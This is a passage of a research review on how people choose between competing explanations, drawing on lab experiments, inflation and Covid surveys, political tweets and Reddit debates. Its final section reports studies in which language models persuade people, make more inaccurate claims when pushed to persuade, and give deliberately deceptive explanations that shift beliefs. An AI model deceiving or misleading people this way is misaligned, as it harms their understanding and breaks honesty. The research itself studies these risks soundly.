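| Bayesian average | 8% | 3% |

The 46% consists of 33% that matched the better-fitting model and 12% that matched the worse-fitting one. Most of the 12% were probably mistakes. Few participants stuck with the worse-fitting model when they saw both colours, and some switched models when the same robots and colour came up again. Allowing for such mistakes, Aina and Schneider estimate that 73% of the people who rely on one model try to pick the better-fitting one.

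The average guess was only about 5 points from the Bayesian answer, but few individual guesses were close to it. An experimenter who looked only at averages could mistake people who each believe just one story for people who weigh both carefully.

Fit was unusually easy to judge here because the two bags were equally likely, so the better-fitting robot was the one that had put more balls of the drawn colour into its bags. Barron and Fries's investors had to judge accounts of a ten-year record, and they followed fit much less closely. But harder problems may not make people weigh more models. Aina and Schneider cite work by Musolff and Zimmermann which found that people rely on a single model more often when the calculations are more complex.

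The main result held in follow-up experiments that changed the set-up. In one, participants didn't know how likely each robot was. In another, they had to press a key five times to see each robot's answer, and they looked at both answers in 84% of rounds.

A third version added another robot. For one of the pairs, its bags were an average of the other two robots' bags, so its answer was the Bayesian one. Across the whole version, participants still chose the best-fitting robot almost three times as often as the added one. A compromise model can never fit best, because its fit is an average of the other two models' fits. Someone who offers a balanced story to correct two one-sided ones has the same disadvantage as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's honest adviser.

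### Becoming surer whatever the ball

People who choose by fit believe more strongly in bag A after seeing a ball of either colour. They use Robot 2 to interpret a purple ball and Robot 1 to interpret an orange one, and both interpretations favour A.

This violates Bayesian updating. Purple comes up 42% of the time in this example, and a Bayesian's answers average to her prior of 50% (0.42 × 60% + 0.58 × 43%), whereas the best-fit answers average to 71%. A learner who knows she will end at 63% or higher whichever ball she sees should be at least 63% confident in A before the draw. Trusting one robot more than the other does not justify the best-fit answers, because any fixed mixture of the two is itself a single model, and under a single model the two colours cannot both be evidence for A.

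Aina and Schneider had 300 cases in which the same participant saw both colours from the same pair of robots. In half of these cases, both guesses were on the same side of 50%. They were on the side that best fit predicts in 41% of all cases, and on the opposite side in 9%.

Random error doesn't explain this. In a later experiment, some participants saw pairs of robots that agreed on which bag each colour favoured and differed only in how strongly. These participants relied on one model about as often as other participants, but under 10% of their pairs of guesses had the inconsistency, compared with 55% for participants whose robots disagreed.

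Nobody cared which bag it was, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result either. The finding is good evidence for the switching between stories that Aina's politician exploits. But participants knew that either robot could be the right one, whereas voters who heard both stories from the same politician might trust neither.

### Explanations that the data contradict

A single ball could not prove either robot wrong. Causal diagrams are easier to refute because they imply that certain variables are unrelated. *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) tested whether people notice when the data contradict a diagram.

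In each round, 414 participants at a laboratory in Zurich chose between two advisers who recommended different investments. The advisers disagreed about how the investment, the participant's bonus and two coloured counters affected one another. In one round, their diagrams had this form:

investment → red counter → bonus → blue counter

investment → blue counter → bonus → red counter

Ambuehl and Thysen fitted both diagrams to the same accurate data and derived the recommendations from them. Participants could open 18 charts, some showing the correlation between two variables and others showing it with a third variable held fixed. Nobody told them how to connect the charts to the diagrams. Simple correlations don't distinguish these two diagrams, since all four variables are related in both. But investment and bonus are unrelated among cases with the same red count if the first diagram is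 right, and among cases with the same blue count if the second is right.

Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three-fifths of participants could use both kinds of chart to reject wrong diagrams, 24% could use only some of the information, and 17.5% made no consistent use of it. Even the best group chose at random in about one round in five. The average participant picked the right adviser in 10 of 14 rounds, when guessing would have given 7.

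The result is still impressive, because only 54% of participants could complete the phrase "correlation does not...". People also do fairly well without a ready-made diagram. *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) found that participants who had to infer the relationships from data alone identified the correct structure 61% of the time.

Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90, did not make participants more accurate. The estimated share who used all the information was 65% at low stakes and 57% at high stakes, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that participants who failed to spot the wrong diagram did not simply lack incentive.

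The most direct way to find the best investment was to estimate it from the chart of investment and bonus, but participants opened that chart in only 26% of cases. This partly supports Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption that people don't compare policies directly with outcomes. But by checking other correlations, most participants still worked out which diagram was wrong.

The same checks would refute both foreign-policy stories. A simple correlation is enough for the opportunity story, but the lever story requires a chart that holds nationalism fixed. A public with the Zurich participants' skills and the same charts would mostly reject both stories, though people who understood only simple correlations might still believe the lever story.

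In four rounds where both advisers were wrong, participants tended to choose the one whose diagram contradicted the data in fewer places, even when his advice was worse. In one low-stakes round, the best investment was about 78 francs. One adviser recommended 36 and the other 8, and 61% of participants followed the second, whose diagram had fewer contradictions. Counting contradictions is a crude way to judge fit, and it doesn't account for how much each error matters for the decision.

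The charts showed true correlations with no chance variation, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader works by fitting a story to chance patterns in a short record. These results therefore don't show that people can resist that persuader.

### Hope, caution and a misreading

When participants couldn't identify the right adviser, they seldom favoured the one who promised the higher payoff. Only 4% of participants did this, while about 18% chose cautiously and another 17.5% picked at random.

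To learn what the others would do without the facts, Ambuehl and Thysen ran a second part in which they withheld the diagrams and charts and told participants that one of the two advisers was right. The high-stakes payoffs, in Swiss francs, were close to these:

| | If Adviser 1 is right | If Adviser 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Adviser 1 | 72 | 18 |
| Follow Adviser 2 | 42 | 48 |

(One sentence in the paper attaches the 18 and the 42 to the opposite advisers, but its list of payoffs for each round agrees with this table.)

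A hopeful person follows Adviser 1 for the chance to get 72, while a cautious one follows Adviser 2 and gets at least 42. When each adviser gave his own predictions, about two-thirds of participants were cautious and a third appeared hopeful.

But an adviser's own predictions form a column of the table. Adviser 1 predicts 72 for people who follow him and 42 for people who follow his rival. Adviser 2 predicts 48 for people who follow him and 18 for people who follow Adviser 1. A participant who reads each column as the two possible results of following that adviser will think Adviser 1 is better in both cases. She has to look in Adviser 2's column to see that following Adviser 1 could pay only 18. Economists call this kind of mistake a *failure of contingent reasoning*. When Ambuehl and Thysen presented the payoffs by row, so that participants saw both possible results of each choice together,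 fewer than a tenth followed Adviser 1.

They then swapped the 18 and the 42 to test which format revealed people's real preferences. Following Adviser 1 now gave both a higher best payoff (72 against 48) and a higher worst payoff (42 against 18). Almost everyone followed him when the payoffs appeared by row, but about a quarter did not when they appeared by column. Cautious people who misread the columns could have made this choice, because Adviser 2's column now contained 48 and 42, which looks safer than 72 and 18. Hope cannot explain it, since Adviser 1 offered the 72. The same misreading makes cautious people look hopeful in the first test and leads them to an obviously worse choice in the second. Ambuehl and Thysen classify 63% of participants as cautious throughout and 21% as cautious but confused by the column format.

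Many participants said that they tried to work out which adviser was right and played safe when they couldn't. More risk-averse participants were less likely to gamble on the higher promise when the payoffs appeared by row. But if the advisers are equally likely to be right, both choices pay 45 francs on average, so even someone who only slightly dislikes risk would prefer Adviser 2. The results are strong evidence against choosing by hope, but they don't show how much money people would give up to avoid the worst case.

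### Voters with little at stake

Eliaz and Spiegler defend their assumption about hope by pointing out that a voter who makes a mistake loses almost nothing by it. Tripling the stakes doesn't test this argument, which concerns stakes close to zero. Hopeful-looking choices did fall slightly at higher stakes, from 36% to 32% when advisers gave their own predictions. Ambuehl and Thysen think higher stakes made participants more careful. Participants might instead have indulged in hope less because it lost them more money, but the test with the swapped payoffs favours the first explanation.

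Participants' skill at rejecting false diagrams may not carry over to politics. They had to stay in the laboratory for at least 75 minutes, so they had little to gain by rushing. In online pilot studies, more than 80% of participants didn't open a single chart. Voters are busy and have no bonus to earn, so they are probably more like the pilot participants in this respect. People who ignore the evidence may choose by hope, but they can also be cautious or pick at random. Political views made no detectable difference to how often the Zurich participants chose the right adviser.

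The misreading could matter more in elections than it did in the laboratory. Parties usually tell voters what will happen if they win and what will happen if their rivals do. A voter who only compares those promises may favour the more optimistic party without enjoying hope. Eliaz and Spiegler's theory might then predict which stories attract part of the public, even if it is wrong about why. Researchers could test this by showing voters what each party's policy would achieve under both parties' explanations. This information should reduce support for the more optimistic story if voters had misread the promises, but not if they had chosen it because it was pleasant to believe.

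Aina and Schneider did not test whether hope affects which model people choose, because their participants had nothing to gain from either bag. They suggest that people with a personal stake might favour the more optimistic model. Researchers have begun to run experiments on this. *Preferences and competing models (Follow-up Study 1)* (Qiao, 2025) registers a follow-up to a study of how biased preferences affect the way people combine models. The follow-up examines whether showing participants each model's correct prediction changes the rule they use.

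## Surveys and political text: causal stories outside the laboratory

People already have opinions about why prices rise or whether masks work, but not about the robots and bags used in laboratory experiments. Researchers who study these existing opinions have to start by recording them. The most detailed record is of opinions about the US inflation of 2021 and 2022, when the annual rate rose from around 2% to 6.2% and eventually to 9.1%.

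### How people explained inflation

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, surveyed about 1,000 US households in each of five months between November 2021 and May 2022, and 111 academic economists in the first of those months. They told respondents the current inflation rate and asked them to write, in full sentences, which factors had caused it to rise.

Research assistants then turned each answer into a causal diagram. They worked from a list of possible causes, such as government spending, labour shortages and price gouging, and drew an arrow wherever the writer linked one cause to another or to inflation. Someone who wrote that the pandemic had disrupted deliveries and kept people from working, and that both had raised prices, would get this diagram:

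pandemic → supply chain problems → inflation

pandemic → labour shortage → inflation

Two assistants coded each answer separately. When one recorded a cause, the other also recorded it 88% of the time, and for arrows the figure was 77%. Andre and colleagues also asked 384 people the question twice, three days apart. The causes they named had a correlation of 0.63 between the two rounds, so the diagrams capture something fairly stable.

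The table shows how many households and experts mentioned each cause in November 2021. Supply-side causes make goods scarcer or more expensive to produce, and demand-side causes make people spend more.

| Cause | Households | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any supply-side cause | 57% | 90% |
| Supply chain problems | 30% | 58% |
| Any demand-side cause | 32% | 84% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
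| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Price gouging | 8% | 0% |

Households also told simpler stories, with 2.8 arrows on average against the experts' 3.6. About a third of their explanations fell into groups that mostly centered on a single cause: the pandemic, bad government or greedy companies. Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame government mismanagement, and Democrats were 26 points more likely to name the pandemic as a root cause.

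Andre and colleagues suggest that many households had a misspecified story, since households differed so much from experts and from one another. This is an inference, because nobody knows the true diagram for certain and no single cause appeared in more than 58% of the experts' answers. An open answer may also leave out part of the respondent's diagram. In the theory, a missing arrow rules out an effect, but in a survey it may only mean that the effect didn't come to mind. A respondent who wrote about empty shelves and didn't mention the central bank might have readily agreed that low interest rates played a part.

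The causes people think of can change quickly. Almost nobody mentioned the conflict between Russia and Ukraine in January 2022, but 28% did in March, after the invasion. Over the same two months, the share who mentioned energy rose from 12% to 28%. People who followed news about inflation gave longer causal chains, and a separate experiment by Andre and colleagues suggests that the news partly explains this.

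### What a supplied story does to expectations

In the first three household surveys, people's forecasts varied with their stories about the past. Compared with otherwise similar respondents, those who blamed government mismanagement expected inflation over the next year to be 1.2 percentage points higher, and those who blamed energy expected it to be 0.7 points higher. Those who mentioned pent-up demand, the spending of money saved during lockdowns, expected inflation five years ahead to be 0.6 points lower. Together, the stories predicted about 10% of the variation in one-year forecasts, which is a lot for this field, where age, income and similar traits predict very little.

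These comparisons control for political views, age and income, but they can't show that the stories caused the forecasts. A gloomy person might both blame the government and make pessimistic forecasts. So Andre and colleagues ran three experiments in which they chose the story.

In April 2022, researchers gave one group an explanation of the inflation surge based on pent-up demand and another group one based on the energy crisis. The first group expected less inflation over the next year, which is consistent with savings running out before energy shortages end. In June, after the central bank had tightened policy substantially, people given an explanation in which loose monetary policy had contributed to the surge expected less inflation than those given the energy explanation.

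The June result is surprising given the earlier surveys. In the winter, people who mentioned loose monetary policy unprompted expected inflation to be 1.0 points higher, a larger gap than for energy. Perhaps they were already unusually worried about inflation. But the central bank had also tightened policy by June, and people who blame loose money for inflation have reason to expect tighter money to fix it. A story's effect on forecasts therefore depends on what people know about the current state of the cause.

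The third experiment tested this directly. Some respondents first read that government spending had driven inflation, and others that energy had. Respondents in each group then received either a high or a low forecast of future government spending. Only those who had read the spending story raised their inflation forecasts in response to the higher spending forecast. This is the closest these surveys come to the situation of Pat and the broker, because the same figure led people to different conclusions depending on which explanation they had read first.

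These experiments assigned stories to respondents at random, which closes the main gap in the survey evidence. They don't show how well the stories would have competed with each other, and nobody stood to gain from the respondents' forecasts. Some respondents may also have treated a story as news about what had happened rather than as a new way to interpret what they knew.

### Who changed their minds about Covid-19 precautions

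Surveys of different people each month can show that a story is spreading, but not who has switched to it. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, a later version of their study of belief cycles, Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2024) followed the same Americans through the first three waves of the pandemic. In up to 29 rounds between March 2020 and July 2021, 8,628 people rated the effectiveness of precautions such as wearing masks and avoiding restaurants, and reported which ones they had taken in the past week.

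Angrisani and colleagues sort the ratings into two causal diagrams. They count anyone who called a precaution somewhat or extremely effective as believing that both the spread of the virus and the precaution affect the risk of infection. They count everyone else, including people who said they were unsure, as believing that only the spread matters.

By this measure, 65% of respondents changed their minds at least once about avoiding restaurants, but occasional answering errors alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose a respondent always believes that avoiding restaurants works but gives a different answer by mistake in 4% of rounds. Over 29 rounds, she has a 69% chance of appearing to change her mind at least once.

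The timing is better evidence. The share of believers rose and fell with the waves of infection, and individuals were more likely to switch towards "effective" after their own perceived risk rose, a pattern that stray answers wouldn't follow. Respondents might have been rating how much danger a precaution removed at the time, which would be small when little virus was circulating. To check this, Angrisani and colleagues later asked about condoms for people with one, five or ten casual partners a year. They also asked about the tetanus vaccine, after telling respondents that only one unvaccinated adult in 8.5 million had caught tetanus. About three-quarters called the precaution effective whatever the risk.

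Republicans switched more than Democrats, younger people more than older ones, and people who heard both sides more than those who heard only one. The estimates imply that the odds of switching were about 35% higher for people who followed both Fox News and public health officials than for those who followed only the officials, and 9% higher than for those who followed only Fox News. However, people choose their own news, and those who were already wavering may have looked for both sides.

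When respondents thought that avoiding restaurants worked, they avoided them 81% of the time, compared with 26% when they didn't think so. This link between belief and behaviour remains when each person's responses are compared only with their own at other times. Causation could still run in either direction, since someone who has gone back to eating out has a motive to believe that restaurants were never the problem.

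To explain the cycles, Angrisani and colleagues adapt Eliaz and Spiegler's theory to people who face different costs. A person who chooses by hope adopts the story that precautions work only if

cost of the precaution ≤ reduction in risk × (1 − share of people already taking it)

Suppose avoiding restaurants cuts the risk of infection by 10 percentage points and 60% of people do it. The average risk is then 6 points below the risk of someone who eats out. A person who believes that precautions are useless expects to face the average risk whatever she does, so she can go out to dinner. If she accepts that they work and stays home, she expects a risk only 4 points below the average. She will therefore accept the truth only if staying home bothers her less than an extra 4-point risk would, which is more likely in a more dangerous wave.

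The calibrated theory explains about 62% of the variation in how many people avoided restaurants, using twelve monthly observations. But a version in which everybody knows that precautions work and weighs their drawbacks does almost exactly as well. The behaviour therefore provides hardly any evidence that people choose by hope. The evidence comes from changes in stated beliefs, which the second version can't produce. Angrisani and colleagues did not calibrate a theory in which people choose by fit, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

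The cycles also do not show the alternation that Eliaz and Spiegler describe, in which a story loses its appeal because people have acted on it. Belief in precautions and their use rose together as the virus spread. A better test would compare counties with the same infection rate but different habits. If people choose stories for the hope they offer, fewer people should believe in masks in counties where most people already wear them.

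Angrisani and colleagues estimate that infections would have been 2.5% to 4.6% lower if everyone had believed that precautions worked. This assumes that the precautions caused the lower infection rates among people who took them. But after controlling for the other precautions, frequent hand-washing is associated with about 21% higher odds of infection. Though only marginally significant, this association suggests that people who took precautions also differed in other ways.

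### Blame and credit in Congress

Politicians supply many of the stories that people repeat in surveys. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) measures how often members of the US Congress tell such stories, using 4.2 million of their tweets from 2012 to 2023. A tweet counts as causal if it links something a political actor did, or might do, to an outcome. A causal tweet is *blame* if its tone is negative and *credit* if its tone is positive. "Their tax bill is driving up your rent" would be blame, but "They are a disgrace" would not, because it mentions no outcome.

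The researchers labelled 3,958 tweets by hand and used them to train a language model, which labelled the rest. The model's labels matched the human ones on 83% of the tweets held back from training. The categories are somewhat blurred, since the human coders agreed with one another on only 67% of the tweets they all read. Of all the tweets, 16% assigned blame and 20% claimed credit. The combined share rose from about a fifth in 2012 to nearly half in 2023, and Bilotta and colleagues still find a rise when they compare the same politicians discussing the same topics.

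It is harder to tell whether such tweets win support, because politicians choose when to post them. A scandal might prompt a senator to blame her opponents and also bring in donations that she would have received without the tweet. Bilotta and colleagues therefore compared donations to the same politician in the same month across counties with more and fewer Twitter users. Those counties may differ in other ways, so the researchers relied on differences in Twitter use that arose by historical accident. Twitter took off at the South by Southwest festival in 2007, and counties where more of the festival's followers joined that year still had more users later.

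To study voting intentions, they used a survey about the 2020 House of Representatives elections. They identified days when every tweet by a district's representative assigned blame, and compared people interviewed in the following week with people interviewed that day or in the six days before. They did the same for days when every tweet assigned credit.

| | Blame | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Small donations, total value | +2.6% | +0.5% |
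| Number of small donors | +1.6% | About zero |
| Intention to vote for the politician | +1.0 point | +0.6 points |

The donation figures are for a county with average Twitter use when the monthly share of such tweets is one standard deviation higher, and they draw on about 40 million donations of under $1,000. The effect of blame on voting is based on 20,154 interviews and faded within two weeks. The effect of credit on voting is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it isn't clearly different from the effect of blame either. The evidence that blame works better than credit therefore comes mainly from the donations.

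Negativity alone doesn't seem to explain the results. When Bilotta and colleagues repeated both analyses with negative tweets that made no causal claim, they found no gain in support. But neither donations nor voting intentions measure readers' causal beliefs. A reader might give money because a tweet made her angry, and anger is the most common emotion in the blame tweets. Blame tweets also received nearly four times as many retweets as others, so they may have won more support partly because more people saw them. Ideologically extreme donors gave more in response to blame and less in response to credit, while moderate donors did the opposite. This pattern looks more like rallying existing supporters than changing anyone's view of the economy.

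Credit tweets are more optimistic and more concerned with the future than blame tweets, yet they brought in less money. This seems to conflict with a theory in which people choose stories that give them hope, but the two may be compatible. Most blame is directed at the other party, and it may imply that things would improve if that party lost power, much like the stories about excluded groups in Eliaz and colleagues' theory. The labels don't record what a tweet implies about the alternative, so we can't use them to tell whether blame tweets offer this kind of hope.

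To examine whether the claims were sound, Bilotta and colleagues also had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini compare 413,836 tweets about the economy with standard macroeconomic reasoning. It judged about 10% to be supported as stated and fewer than 1% to have no support. The rest described a recognisable mechanism but left out important conditions. Claims that assigned blame needed major qualifications in 44% of cases, compared with 16% for claims that assigned credit. These are one AI system's judgements, and a tweet leaves little room for caveats. Still, the results suggest that politicians mislead more by treating one cause among several as the whole explanation than by inventing causes.

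### Anecdotes in online debates

Donations are an indirect sign of persuasion, but the Reddit forum ChangeMyView has a direct one. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and reply with a delta symbol to any comment that changes their mind. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments that read more like stories earn more deltas.

Seven annotators judged whether each of 620 posts and comments contained a story, and the researchers trained a language model to predict the share of annotators who would say yes. They then applied it to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. After allowing for comment length and for differences among commenters and among posters, a comment with a story score one standard deviation higher had 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta. When they divided comments into stories and non-stories, the odds ratio was 1.86. Only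 about 1% of comments earn a delta, so this ratio would raise a comment's chance from 1% to about 1.8%.

A "story" here is an account of events involving people, such as a commenter's memory of a bad first date. It doesn't need a likelihood function or a causal diagram. A comment with a clear causal argument but no characters would score low. The result is relevant to how people present explanations, but it doesn't test the theories of model persuasion or competing causal diagrams.

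It also doesn't show that adding an anecdote would make a given comment more persuasive. The analysis does not control for topic, and people may tell personal stories mostly in debates about dating or family life, where posters may also be readier to change their minds. Two earlier studies of the same forum, using a different story detector, found weak links between stories and persuasion. Nabhani and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their graded score, which keeps information that a yes-or-no label loses. Their result for surprise depended on the measure, since surprise lowered the odds of a delta when they used a graded score but raised them when they recorded only whether a comment contained any.

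### Do rival stories use different variables?

Eliaz and Spiegler's theory predicts that the variable that best supports one policy will often differ from the one that best supports its opposite. The inflation survey broadly fits this prediction, as Republicans talked about mismanagement and government spending, and Democrats about the pandemic and corporate greed. All four could have raised prices at once, so people on each side could keep their own story without disputing the other side's facts. The pandemic beliefs fit less well, because believers and sceptics had the same three variables in mind (the spread of the virus, the precaution and infection) and disagreed about only one causal link.

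Both kinds of disagreement appear in *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (Pournaki, 2025), which analyses 19 million German-language tweets on trending topics from March 2021 to July 2023. Pournaki used retweet patterns to divide users into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. Software then extracted statements about who did what to whom, and a language model labelled each relationship as supportive, hostile or neutral. He kept the relationships that the two camps described in opposite ways and read the most retweeted tweets describing them.

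On the war in Ukraine, the camps mostly gave different roles to the same actors. Left-leaning users blamed Vladimir Putin for starting the war and supported sending weapons to Ukraine. Right-leaning users blamed NATO and Europe for pushing Russia into it. Both camps said they wanted peace. On Covid-19, the right-leaning story included an additional actor, Bill Gates.

This method is good at finding points of conflict, but it can't show how common they are, because Pournaki deliberately set aside the relationships on which the camps agreed. He measured how users described actors, and the causal stories come from his own reading of the tweets. The tweets also don't show whether people joined a camp because of its story or adopted the story because they belonged to the camp.

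Finding that partisans name different causes of inflation would be only weak evidence for the theory, since they might blame whatever they already disliked. A better test would check whether the causes each party's supporters name have historically been linked to both the policy they favour and the good outcome, as the theory requires.

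## Experiments with AI-written arguments and explanations

People choose which stories to tweet or repeat in a survey, so it is hard to tell what effect the stories have. An AI language model will argue for whatever position a researcher assigns it, and can argue with thousands of people at once. Researchers have used these models to run persuasion experiments far larger than Barron and Fries's experiments with human advisers.

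### What language models change

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can judge an explanation but can't come up with a new one. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives this assumption a mathematical basis. His persuader has a list of true facts and wants to choose ones that will raise a listener's belief in a claim above a given level. With 20 facts, there are over a million possible selections. Picking the most favourable facts one at a time may not work, because each fact can change what the others imply. An investment manager's high return suggests skill, for example, until the client hears how much risk the manager took. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but computer scientists know of no method that always finds one quickly, and most believe none exists.

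The proof concerns the hardest cases, and others can be easy. For example, if the facts are separate measurements of the same quantity, the persuader can report the highest ones. The proof is about choosing facts, though Wojtowicz argues that choosing a model to interpret public facts is an equivalent problem. The proof applies to machines as much as to people, so the hardest cases are hard for a language model too. But a language model can produce a plausible attempt in seconds and at almost no cost, while a lawyer or broker might need hours.

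When each attempt takes little effort, a persuader can try many. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose slogans for a clothing brand and to estimate how each slogan would affect customers' beliefs, then used the estimates to improve the slogans. In their theory, a slogan changes the customer's prior, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader can't change it. The customers were simulated, so the experiment shows that such a search is possible but not that it would work on people.

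Language models also make it easier to tailor a message. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker had to speak to Pat and Oscar separately to sell to both. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes the work of profiling people and writing for each one as a basic constraint on such targeting. A chatbot can profile a client and tailor its message in a private conversation. It can also answer objections, so a client who asks what it would have said if the fund had lost money gets an immediate reply.

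### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants had text conversations with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

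The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across conditions. Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques, such as recasting an argument in moral terms that suit the listener, did worse than this simple instruction. Differences in the number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions.

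An AI system whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers judged 81% of all claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to focus on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

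The false claims may have been a side effect of producing more claims, rather than what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages from language models could change opinions even on polarised subjects such as a carbon tax. Conversations seemed to be more persuasive than single messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This might be because the models could answer objections, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more claims. *Testing theories of political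 persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller pair of US studies, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

People's opinions of well-known politicians moved less. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the top two candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (2025), Bailey and Torres report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found remained more than a month later.

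In these elections, models persuaded voters more effectively with evidence about policy than by discussing personality, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent, so a voter who discounted both sides' chatbots equally would still have gotten a distorted picture.

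### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier research found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, in which the two had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human competition. In their first three experiments, people discussed UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers again measured the change in agreement:

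| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were also coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

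Limiting the AI to shorter, slower replies made much more difference. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of information explains the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages at once, and shorter, slower messages also give people more time to think of counterarguments.

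It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include a claim that suits the listener. This last possibility resembles Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of networks, in which somebody is more likely to find a convincing interpretation when more people are talking.

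The AI could also persuade people to give money. In a fourth experiment, it competed with canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 14,779 UK adults, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Its participants could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

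Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters less to a persuader who needs a signature, a sale or a vote in the same week.

### New facts or new interpretations?

These experiments don't test model persuasion directly, because the AI chose the facts as well as the interpretation. Someone who heard 37 claims in a conversation probably learned things she hadn't known. Grossman and Milgrom analysed this kind of persuasion, in which the persuader selects facts. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, studied such selection using other language models as the audience. Training made even a small model much better at deciding what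 to reveal, but they didn't test interpretation either.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared the effect of the same verdict with and without an explanation. Each of the 1,192 US participants rated 20 statements, either all news headlines or all trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

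The wrong verdicts had a large effect by themselves, and explanations increased it:

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The explanations also added factual claims. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with the claim that the organisation was planning a bus tour for a campaign with a similar theme. A reader who became more confident in the headline may have been responding to the claim about the bus tour, which would be new evidence if it were true.

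The results on logical validity are more informative about interpretation. Danry and colleagues called an explanation invalid if the verdict wouldn't follow from it even if the explanation were true. Participants believed false headlines less, by an estimated 0.35 points, when the deceptive explanation was invalid. (One sentence in the paper says belief increased, but the estimate and the heading both indicate a decrease.) So people paid some attention to whether the explanation supported the verdict, much as Barron and Fries's investors paid some to fit. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines that the AI called false. The study used only 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in other ways.

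The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. But if people's first ratings usually leaned the right way, honest explanations had less room to change them. The researchers also didn't preregister this comparison. At least one trivia item is also mislabeled. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results given here are all for headlines.

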